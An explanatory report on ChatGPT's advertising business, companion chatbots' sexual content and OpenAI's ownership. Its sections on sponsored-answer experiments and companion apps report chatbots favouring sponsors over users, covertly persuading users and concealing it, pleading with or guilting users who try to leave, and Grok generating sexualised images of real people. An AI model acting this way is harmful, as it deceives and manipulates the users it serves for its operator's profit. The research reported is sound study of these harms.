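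A year later OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, who had run the Facebook app and then the grocery delivery company Instacart, to lead its consumer products. Simo announced the ads on 16 January 2026 in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February with logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. People on the more expensive plans see no ads. The first ads appeared below answers, separate from them and labelled as sponsored. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a meal kit ad shown to someone researching recipes. According to TechInformed, OpenAI did not show ads in temporary chats or after ChatGPT had generated an image.

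OpenAI at first dealt with a few large advertisers and asked each to commit at least $200,000, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI begins tightly controlled ad test on ChatGPT with US$200,000 minimum buy* (2026). In May it opened a self-service system that small businesses can use. By August it was selling ads in Britain, Brazil and Japan, and it added much of Southeast Asia in September. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. OpenAI said in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October, that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns since the launch, a total that includes any who tried it once and left.

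Companies often report young businesses' sales as an annualised run rate, which scales up a recent period to a full year. ChatGPT's ads had reached a rate of $100 million by the start of April, according to The Next Web (2026), and $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December, Friar said that the rate had passed $2 billion less than a month before Cyber Monday, the big online shopping day. She said that sales on Cyber Monday itself were equivalent to $3 billion a year, which is about $8 million in one day. Friar added that she didn't want to "oversell it", and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) points out that shops compete hardest for ads at that time of year.

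It is unclear how well the ads work for the businesses that buy them. Advertising agencies complained in late August that they were not seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI responded a few days later with figures, including some for an online shop whose ads brought in three times what they cost over 28 days. But OpenAI picked this example from tens of thousands of advertisers, so it is weak evidence of how the typical advertiser does.

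### Why OpenAI wanted another source of revenue

OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion in 2025. The Financial Times reported in October of that year that about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users paid for a subscription. OpenAI could raise prices for those subscribers or find a way to earn money from the other users.

OpenAI's revenue grew very quickly in 2026, though less than headlines suggested. In September several news outlets put its annualised revenue at $70 billion, but the comparable figure under its own accounting was $50 billion (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The higher figure was meant to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would be under Anthropic's method. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense,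 while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales.

OpenAI then expected to reach an actual run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. The rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that revenue for the quarter was nearly 20% below the company's internal projections. Ads, at a rate of $2 billion, made up about 4% of the total. They matter more for their growth, since ad revenue doubled in under three months while total revenue stayed flat.

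OpenAI's spending plans assume far more revenue than this. In November 2025, Altman said the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and neither shows how much OpenAI could cancel. Even the smaller figure averages $120 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in November 2025.

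OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, so the public cannot yet read its accounts or the terms of its contracts. MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) predicted that the IPO would add to the pressure to make money from ads. The company had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, so it is in no immediate danger of running out of cash. But missing its projections shortly before an IPO gives it a strong reason to seek quick revenue. In December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue rather than gaining users.

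### Estimating the revenue from ads

A simple formula gives the yearly revenue from ads:

revenue = users × ads each user sees in a year × price per thousand views ÷ 1,000

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026. Ads can't reach all of them, because some subscribe to ad-free plans, are under 18, don't log in or live in countries without ads. Suppose that half, or 600 million, can see ads. The Information reported in January that OpenAI was asking advertisers for about $60 per thousand views, which is expensive for online advertising. If each person saw one ad a week, the revenue would be:

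600 million × 52 × $60 ÷ 1,000 = $1.87 billion

This is close to the $2 billion rate that OpenAI reached in November, but the match is weak evidence because OpenAI doesn't publish how many ads people see. In most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, so the price per thousand views could also be much lower. At $20 per thousand views, OpenAI would have to show each person three ads a week to earn the same revenue. The table shows yearly revenue from 600 million people.

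| Ads per person per week | At $20 per thousand views | At $60 per thousand views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.6 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 3 | $1.9 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 7 | $4.4 billion | $13.1 billion |

Analysts disagree widely about how much ChatGPT's ad revenue can grow. The securities firm New Street Research forecast that it would exceed $100 billion a year in under four years, according to MediaPost's *How Do You Top $100B In Ad Revenue* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026) reported that the market research firm Emarketer strongly doubted OpenAI's own targets. At $60 per thousand views, $100 billion a year would require 2 billion people to see more than two ads every day. That is modest for social media, where people scroll through hundreds of posts, but they may ask a chatbot only a few questions.

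OpenAI can increase its ad revenue by reaching more people, showing each person more ads or charging more per view. People see more ads if they send more messages, or if a larger share of answers carries an ad. Advertisers will pay more per view if the ads lead to more sales, which is more likely when OpenAI knows a lot about the user and can reach them just before they decide what to buy. Showing more ads and charging more per view therefore give OpenAI an incentive to weaken its promises to users.

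### What OpenAI promised, and who can check

Simo's announcement set out five principles: mission alignment, answer independence, conversation privacy, choice and control, and long-term value. Outsiders can check some of these much more easily than others.

Answer independence means that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has said that the model writing an answer has no information about the ad that will appear below it. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing how often the answers recommend a sponsor. If sponsorship raised the share of answers recommending a product from 20% to 40%, about 80 answers from each type of account would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 from each.

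Even a large test of this kind would miss any influence that affected both types of account. Suppose OpenAI chose between two versions of a model partly by which brought in more ad revenue. The chosen model might steer conversations towards shopping without being shown an ad, and subscribers would get the same model. The April 2025 update shows how a company can select for behaviour it never intended. There is no public evidence that OpenAI uses ad revenue this way, and its internal test results would be the best place to look.

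The promise also becomes harder to apply when people can talk to the ad. Simo wrote in January that users might soon be able to question an ad before buying. The Next Web warned in April that a conversational format then in development could blur the line between commercial and other content. In September, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* described an option for advertisers to promote conversations with a "business agent". ChatGPT's answers could remain independent while users spent more time in the app talking to an advertiser's sales agent.

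OpenAI promises to keep conversations hidden from advertisers and never to sell users' data to them. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Outsiders can inspect what advertisers' tools display, but they can't see how OpenAI handles conversations internally.

A click on an ad can reveal something about a conversation even if OpenAI shares no part of the chat with the advertiser. OpenAI matches ads to the topic under discussion, and advertisers can add tracking tags to their links, according to OpenAI's help page for advertisers. If a recruitment firm runs an ad written for people who want to leave their jobs, it can guess what someone who arrives through that ad's link had been discussing.

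OpenAI has also widened the information it uses to choose ads. In January it described ads based on the current conversation, with personalisation that users could turn off. In February it also listed past chats and past interactions with ads. By August it was offering "custom audiences", for which advertisers usually supply a list of people to target, and a pixel, which is code on an advertiser's website that reports what visitors do there. These tools are standard in online advertising and compatible with the promise as OpenAI worded it. But a user who read only the January announcement would probably not have expected all of them.

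Choice and control is the easiest promise to check, since anyone can open the settings. Users can turn off personalisation and delete their ad data. They can avoid ads by buying a more expensive plan or, on the free plan, by accepting fewer messages a day. OpenAI says it will always offer some way to avoid ads, but it hasn't promised a particular price or message limit, so it could raise the price or lower the limit without breaking its promise.

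From the start, OpenAI's advertising rules excluded under-18s and sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics, but OpenAI worded the rules as applying "during our test" and said it would expand as its safeguards matured. Researchers can check the exclusion of topics by asking ChatGPT about them and seeing whether ads appear. The exclusion of minors is harder to check because it depends partly on OpenAI's guess at a user's age.

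The principle of long-term value is the most vulnerable to commercial pressure. In January OpenAI wrote under this heading, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and said it put trust and user experience above revenue. In the February post, the text under the same heading was about helping people discover products. The post's closing list of what would "always remain true" covered independence, privacy and control but not time spent. OpenAI has not withdrawn the January promise, but outsiders can't easily test it because they would need to know how managers choose when trust and revenue conflict.

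OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. This is mildly reassuring, but the company did not publish the measures. A low dismissal rate could also mean that people ignored or did not notice the ads. The remaining principle, mission alignment, is that advertising supports OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. This is too broad to test, since any profitable ad could help pay for that mission.

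### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the test began and explained why in a New York Times essay. Hitzig did not think ads were wrong in themselves and expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. Hitzig worried mainly about later ads, because OpenAI was building a business that would give it strong reasons to override its own rules.

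In the essay, Hitzig cited Facebook as a precedent. The company once promised people control over their data and a vote on policy changes, but later dropped the votes. Hitzig argued that ChatGPT's users had confided their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs partly because they thought they were talking to something with no hidden agenda. Hitzig warned that an advertiser with access to the patterns in that material could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent.

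OpenAI's added targeting tools and conversational ad formats roughly match the drift that Hitzig predicted. But the company has not openly broken any of its principles so far, and ten months is a short time to judge by. Facebook is also only one precedent. Newspapers sold advertising for more than a century, and many did fairly well at keeping advertisers from influencing their reporting, helped by professional norms and by readers who could compare rival papers. Chatbot users would find such comparisons harder because each sees different answers.

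Hitzig proposed several alternatives to trusting OpenAI's promises. Businesses that profit from AI could pay a surcharge to fund free access for the public. If OpenAI kept the ads, an independent body could have binding power over how it used conversations, or users could control their data through a trust or cooperative. A surcharge would remove the conflict of interest most directly, but business customers could switch to a rival that didn't charge one. An independent body would let OpenAI keep the ad revenue and would help verify its promises, because the body's members could see internal records that outsiders can't.

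### Anthropic's promise and the argument about access

Days before the test began, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* (2026) to keep Claude free of ads. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers and unrequested product placements. It argued that even ads kept separate from answers would create an incentive to maximise engagement, and that the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic also aired television commercials around the Super Bowl with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In them, a chatbot-like adviser interrupted personal advice to promote a product.

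Altman called the commercials funny but dishonest, because OpenAI's principles forbade ads of that kind. His objection is fair, since the commercials showed something quite unlike a labelled box below an answer. But it does not address Anthropic's argument about engagement, which also applies to ads kept separate from answers. Altman also accused Anthropic of serving an expensive product to rich people and said that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the entire United States.

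The promise costs Anthropic much less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Anthropic also said that it would explain its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the policy, which leaves it room to change the policy later. Still, users would notice visible ads in Claude at once, so Anthropic couldn't abandon that part of its promise quietly.

The best argument for OpenAI's ads is that many people cannot afford a subscription. *OpenAI Flips the Switch* reported that Altman acknowledged in January that many people would like to use AI heavily without paying. People who don't want to pay are different from people who can't, but both groups are large. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reported that Go costs ₹399 a month in India, or about $4.40. Even that lower price would be a real expense for a student or a low-paid worker there, and anyone without a suitable way to pay online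 can't subscribe at all.

ChatGPT offered a free plan for more than three years before it had ads, so free access can exist without them. But investors and subscribers were paying for it, and investors may not want to do so indefinitely. Ad revenue at an annual rate of $2 billion would cover about half of the $4 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimated OpenAI spent serving free users in 2025. The audience has grown since then, and people use more demanding models, so the share in late 2026 could be higher or lower.

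Advertisers generally pay less to reach people with less to spend. A free user in a poor country may therefore bring in less ad revenue than they cost to serve, and ads shown to richer users would have to make up the difference. That would put some pressure on OpenAI to offer the best free service where ads earn the most. OpenAI could support its claim about access by publishing how the free plan's message limits and models have changed in each country since ads began there.

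### Experiments on sponsored answers

Researchers have tested what happens when a chatbot puts advertising inside its answers, which OpenAI says ChatGPT will not do. These experiments help indicate how much users benefit from OpenAI's promise to keep answers independent of advertising.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models act when the interests of the company deploying them conflict with the user's. Most of the models put the company first in at least some situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of trials, and GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up sponsored options in 94%. Developers have since replaced both models. The researchers set up the conflict themselves, so the results do not show that OpenAI's ads affect ChatGPT, but they suggest that a model's training would not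 reliably protect users if a company told the model about its sponsors.

In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later published as *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Tang, Sun and colleagues found that users also struggle to notice ads in a chatbot's replies. They built a chatbot that worked personalised product promotions into its replies, and assigned 179 participants to a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Participants rated the replies with unlabelled ads more highly, but once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less. A company that relied on ratings alone could therefore conclude that hidden advertising improved its product, much as OpenAI's tests had favoured flattery.

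In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had 2,012 people choose a book from a large online catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to pick these, 61% did so, compared with 22% of those who saw them promoted in search results. Most participants did not notice the chatbot's attempts to persuade them. A "sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect, and when the researchers told the model to hide these attempts, fewer than 10% of participants detected them.

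Since a fifth of the books were sponsored, about 20% of people would have chosen one even if promotion had no effect. Ordinary search placement therefore barely changed what people chose, while a persuasive chatbot tripled the rate. People may resist less when choosing a free book than when spending their own money on a holiday or a loan, so the effect could be smaller in real purchases. But the gap is large enough to suggest that format matters a great deal. OpenAI's original ads, in a separate box under the answer, are more like the search results, while its business agents are more like the chatbot. The experiment gives little reason to think that a label would be enough to protect people who talk to those agents.

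## Companion chatbots and sexual content

A companion chatbot plays a character, such as a friend or a romantic partner, in a conversation that may go on for months. Most companion apps earn more the longer the relationship lasts, through subscriptions, in-app purchases or ads. Many users want romance or sex from these characters, so companies must decide how much to allow and how to keep children out. Meta, xAI and OpenAI faced these decisions between 2024 and 2026.

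### Meta's rules for conversations with minors

Meta put AI characters into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which many teenagers use. In August 2025 Reuters revealed Meta's internal rules for staff and contractors on how the chatbots could behave. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, which ran to more than 200 pages, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

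Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were errors and contradicted company policy, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. The document spelled out the permission with sample replies, and several departments had approved it, which makes a mistake less plausible, even in a document that long. In the US Senate, Hawley (2025) demanded that Meta preserve its records, and Markey repeated an earlier call to keep minors away from the company's chatbots altogether.

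Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had been involved in the question since at least early 2024. This came out through a lawsuit that New Mexico filed against Meta in 2023 over dangers to children on its social networks. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the state's attorney general won a legal dispute over bringing chatbot records into the case. Meta had called the request "entirely infeasible" so close to the trial.

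The records became public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to companions that safety staff warned were capable of sexual interactions. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) gives details that are more mixed than the headline. One employee wrote in February 2024 that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from creating underage romantic characters. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and justified by "general principles of choice and non-censorship". In March, two employees discussed his rejection of parental controls, and one said staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off.

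Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that the state cited, and Stone accused the attorney general of cherry-picking. According to the messages, Zuckerberg's reason was free expression, not revenue. A commercial motive is plausible, since Meta profits from teenagers' attention, but it remains an inference. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

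Meta eventually did much of what its safety staff had wanted. It announced parental controls in October 2025. In January 2026, nearly two years after the discussion of parental controls, it removed teenagers' access to the companions until a new version was ready.

### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico won both phases of its trial against Meta. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks its platforms posed to young users. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury and ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026).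 Meta said it would appeal against both decisions.

The case against Meta in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court was mostly about social media, and the court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) has only a few paragraphs on chatbots. Judge Biedscheid observed that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its age checks, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use its chatbots as instructed. The judgment requires Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate such interactions with a minor. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, note that the new safeguards have no deadline and apply only in New Mexico.

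Judge Biedscheid was more cautious about features that Meta's rivals also use. The judge agreed that autoplay and infinite scroll make the apps hard for teenagers to put down but did not ban them, partly because of free-speech law and partly because banning them only on Meta's apps could put the company at an unreasonable disadvantage. A lawsuit against one company is therefore a poor way to remove a feature that the whole industry profits from.

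Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reported that the two penalties came to $942 million and that investors seemed unconcerned. The total was less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion. Later in August, the company agreed to pay 47 states and several other jurisdictions up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). The maximum is more than three months' profit, but the states' claims were about addictive social media, so the settlement is at most an indirect warning about chatbots.

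### Meta's use of chats to target ads

Since December 2025 Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea at first. Elsewhere, people could opt out only by not using the AI. Meta can therefore earn money from a chatbot conversation even if no ad appears in it.

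Meta promised not to target ads using conversations about sensitive subjects, including religion, health, politics and sexual orientation. Outsiders can't easily check how its systems sort conversations, and some intimate subjects, such as a recent break-up, don't clearly fit any of these categories. Meta's record also makes the promise harder to trust. According to Picchi, in *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion to New Mexico*, a jury in a separate New Mexico case found that the company had deceived consumers for years about its privacy policies, which led to the $25 billion order.

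### xAI's companions and the image scandal

Musk's xAI went further than Meta or OpenAI and made sexual content a selling point. In July 2025 it added animated companions to the Grok app. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious character with an affection score that rose as the user talked to it. A high score unlocked more sexual behaviour, so the app rewarded people for continuing to talk. At the time, Apple's App Store rated Grok suitable for children aged 12 and over.

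A much larger scandal followed in the last days of 2025, when users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared undressed or in revealing clothes. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

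The campaign group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images. Its figure for children is based on about 100 images in that sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low, and the difficulty of judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. The group also had a hostile relationship with X, which had sued it in 2023 and lost in the trial court. Even so, both estimates are well over a million images in less than two weeks.

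On 9 January 2026 xAI restricted image requests on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a "premium service". Less than a week later, xAI said it would stop all users, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The Washington Post reported in February that Musk had pushed xAI's staff to increase "user active seconds", a measure of time spent talking to Grok, and that the company had loosened its controls on sexual material as part of this effort. If so, this is the most direct link between engagement and sexual content at any of the three companies. But the report relied heavily on unnamed former employees. Musk, whose share awards at Tesla and SpaceX depend largely on market value, had also advertised Grok from the start as less restricted than its rivals, and might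 have loosened the controls for that reason alone.

Regulators reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general also opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop producing the images. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris office in February.

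### OpenAI's plan for adult content

In August 2025 an interviewer asked Altman for an example of a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning the AI race. He replied that OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. Two months later, he announced that ChatGPT would provide erotica to verified adults in December, under a principle of treating "adult users like adults". After complaints, he added that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

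The announcement came in the same month as the Code Orange over competition, which is a reason to suspect a commercial motive. The August remark by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also shows that he expected sexual content to help the company grow. But nobody has published a document in which OpenAI's managers justify the plan by its effect on users or revenue.

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, objected in a New York Times essay. He argued that OpenAI had not shown that it had fixed its users' mental health problems, and that it should publish evidence before adding intense sexual relationships to the product. He did not oppose erotica for adults in principle.

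The Wall Street Journal later reported that the plan had also met strong opposition inside the company. OpenAI's outside advisers on well-being warned against it, partly because users might become emotionally dependent. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had also opposed the plan. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and gave another reason, which Beiermeister disputed. The Journal also reported that OpenAI's system for guessing users' ages had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, which would have given them access to the adult version of ChatGPT.

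OpenAI missed its December date and then postponed the launch again. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. In September there was still no launch date, and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI reconsidered before it launched anything, whereas Meta and xAI changed course after public exposure. By March 2026, OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons for caution. It was defending lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and preparing for an IPO, and its new advertisers generally prefer to avoid sexual content. The commercial benefit of erotica may have looked much smaller than it had in October 2025.

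In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with tighter limits on sexual content and a ban on suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, took this as an admission that the company knew how to remove harmful features and chose to keep them for adults. That doesn't quite follow, since adults can reasonably want things that are unsuitable for a 13-year-old, but it is fair to ask whether Elgan's criticism applies to simulated affection. According to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, Common Sense Media found in October that the teen version failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk.

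### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps can also retain users through emotional pressure, without any sexual content. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% included an explicit goodbye, and the share rose with the length of the conversation. A goodbye gives the app a chance to respond before the user leaves.

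The researchers tested six popular apps. An AI model played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two people independently judged whether each of the 1,200 replies was emotionally manipulative. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, some pleaded not to be abandoned, and a few acted out physically holding the user back. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, which brings the share across all six apps to 31%.

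Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. That fits a commercial explanation, but Flourish is a single app, and Chai had the lowest rate of the other five even though it carried ads. On some of the apps, users write the characters themselves, and a popular character may be clingy because its author wanted drama. The test can't show whether anyone designed the apps to behave as they did.

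Two experiments then measured the effects. In the first, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the second, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app and to criticise it to others.

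| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
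| Pleads not to be abandoned | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times, though the averages for messages sent imply nearly 16. Time spent rose at most sixfold, or about 80 extra seconds. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies, as people stayed to object. Of 250 participants who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, as if to spare the chatbot's feelings.

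The pleading and the acted restraint made people angry and much more inclined to leave the app, so a company that used them might lose customers. The hint worked best and had no significant effect on people's intention to leave or complain, so it would still come out ahead in an A/B test that tracked both time spent and complaints. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

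The participants were paid to talk to a companion they had not chosen and had no attachment to. People who have confided in the same character for a year might find it harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore messages urging them to stay. The second experiment also measured only stated intentions.

### Adult choice and comfort for lonely people

Defenders of companion chatbots argue that adults are entitled to choose legal entertainment and relationships, even if other people find them sad or distasteful. They add that novels and films contain plenty of sex, and that a text conversation with a fictional character doesn't involve another person who could be harmed. Some users value the option. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, users described something like grief, which could show how much it had meant to them or how dependent they had become.

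There is also evidence that companions can comfort people. In earlier experiments, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, largely because people felt heard. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said the chatbot had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and relied on users' memories, but even a small real effect would matter a lot.

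These findings mostly concern short-term relief or users' own reports. In the loneliness trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, heavy users tended to be lonelier, though the trial couldn't show that the chatbot was the cause. Both results could be true if an occasional conversation helps but hours of use a day leave less time for other people. No long trial has yet randomly assigned people to use a romantic companion or go without one.

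Respect for adults' choices is a strong reason to let people request sexual content, if the company can tell who is an adult. It does little to justify manipulative replies to users who say goodbye, because those users have already chosen to leave.

### Companion chatbot laws

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

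New York's law, in force since November 2025, has similar requirements on suicide and disclosure. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

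In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred operators from offering companion chatbots to minors unless they could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, including sexual interactions. The governor said it might amount to a total ban for minors. An early draft of SB 243 would also have restricted reward systems that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. SB 243 therefore regulates what companions must disclose and some of what they can show children, but leaves companies largely free to decide how strongly to encourage adults to keep talking.

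## Ownership and personal fortunes at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, but investors and staff now own most of the business. A nonprofit still appoints its board. Altman, the chief executive, owns almost none of the business, while Greg Brockman, the president, has a stake worth about $25 billion. Comparing the two men is therefore useful for judging how much a leader's shareholding matters.

### From nonprofit to capped profit

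Altman, Brockman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A nonprofit can pay salaries, but it has no owners and can't sell shares or distribute profits, so OpenAI couldn't offer investors a return or match the share awards that rivals gave their researchers.

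In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and staff could earn a return from it up to a limit, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. In its announcement, OpenAI set the limit for the first investors at 100 times their investment and said that later investors would probably get a lower one. With a limit of 100 times, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If their stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would have gone to the nonprofit.

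A cap this high matters only if the company becomes enormously valuable. Until then, a capped investor wants growth as much as any other investor. The cap was meant for a future in which AGI produced so much wealth that it would be wrong for a few shareholders to keep it all.

The 2019 announcement also set rules on conflicts of interest. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could have a financial stake in the company at any one time, and those directors couldn't vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

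By 2024 OpenAI wanted to drop the cap and become a more ordinary company. Its first plan, announced that December, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, described the intended result as a typical public benefit corporation (PBC) and a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. In April 2025, nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In May, after agreeing to leave the nonprofit in control, OpenAI sent its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

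### Who owns OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group can issue ordinary shares with no limit on returns. According to Fortune (2025), people involved saw this as critical to raising the billions of dollars that OpenAI needed for models and data centres.

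| Holder | Share in October 2025 | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% | $135 billion |
| Other investors, current and former staff | 47% | $235 billion |

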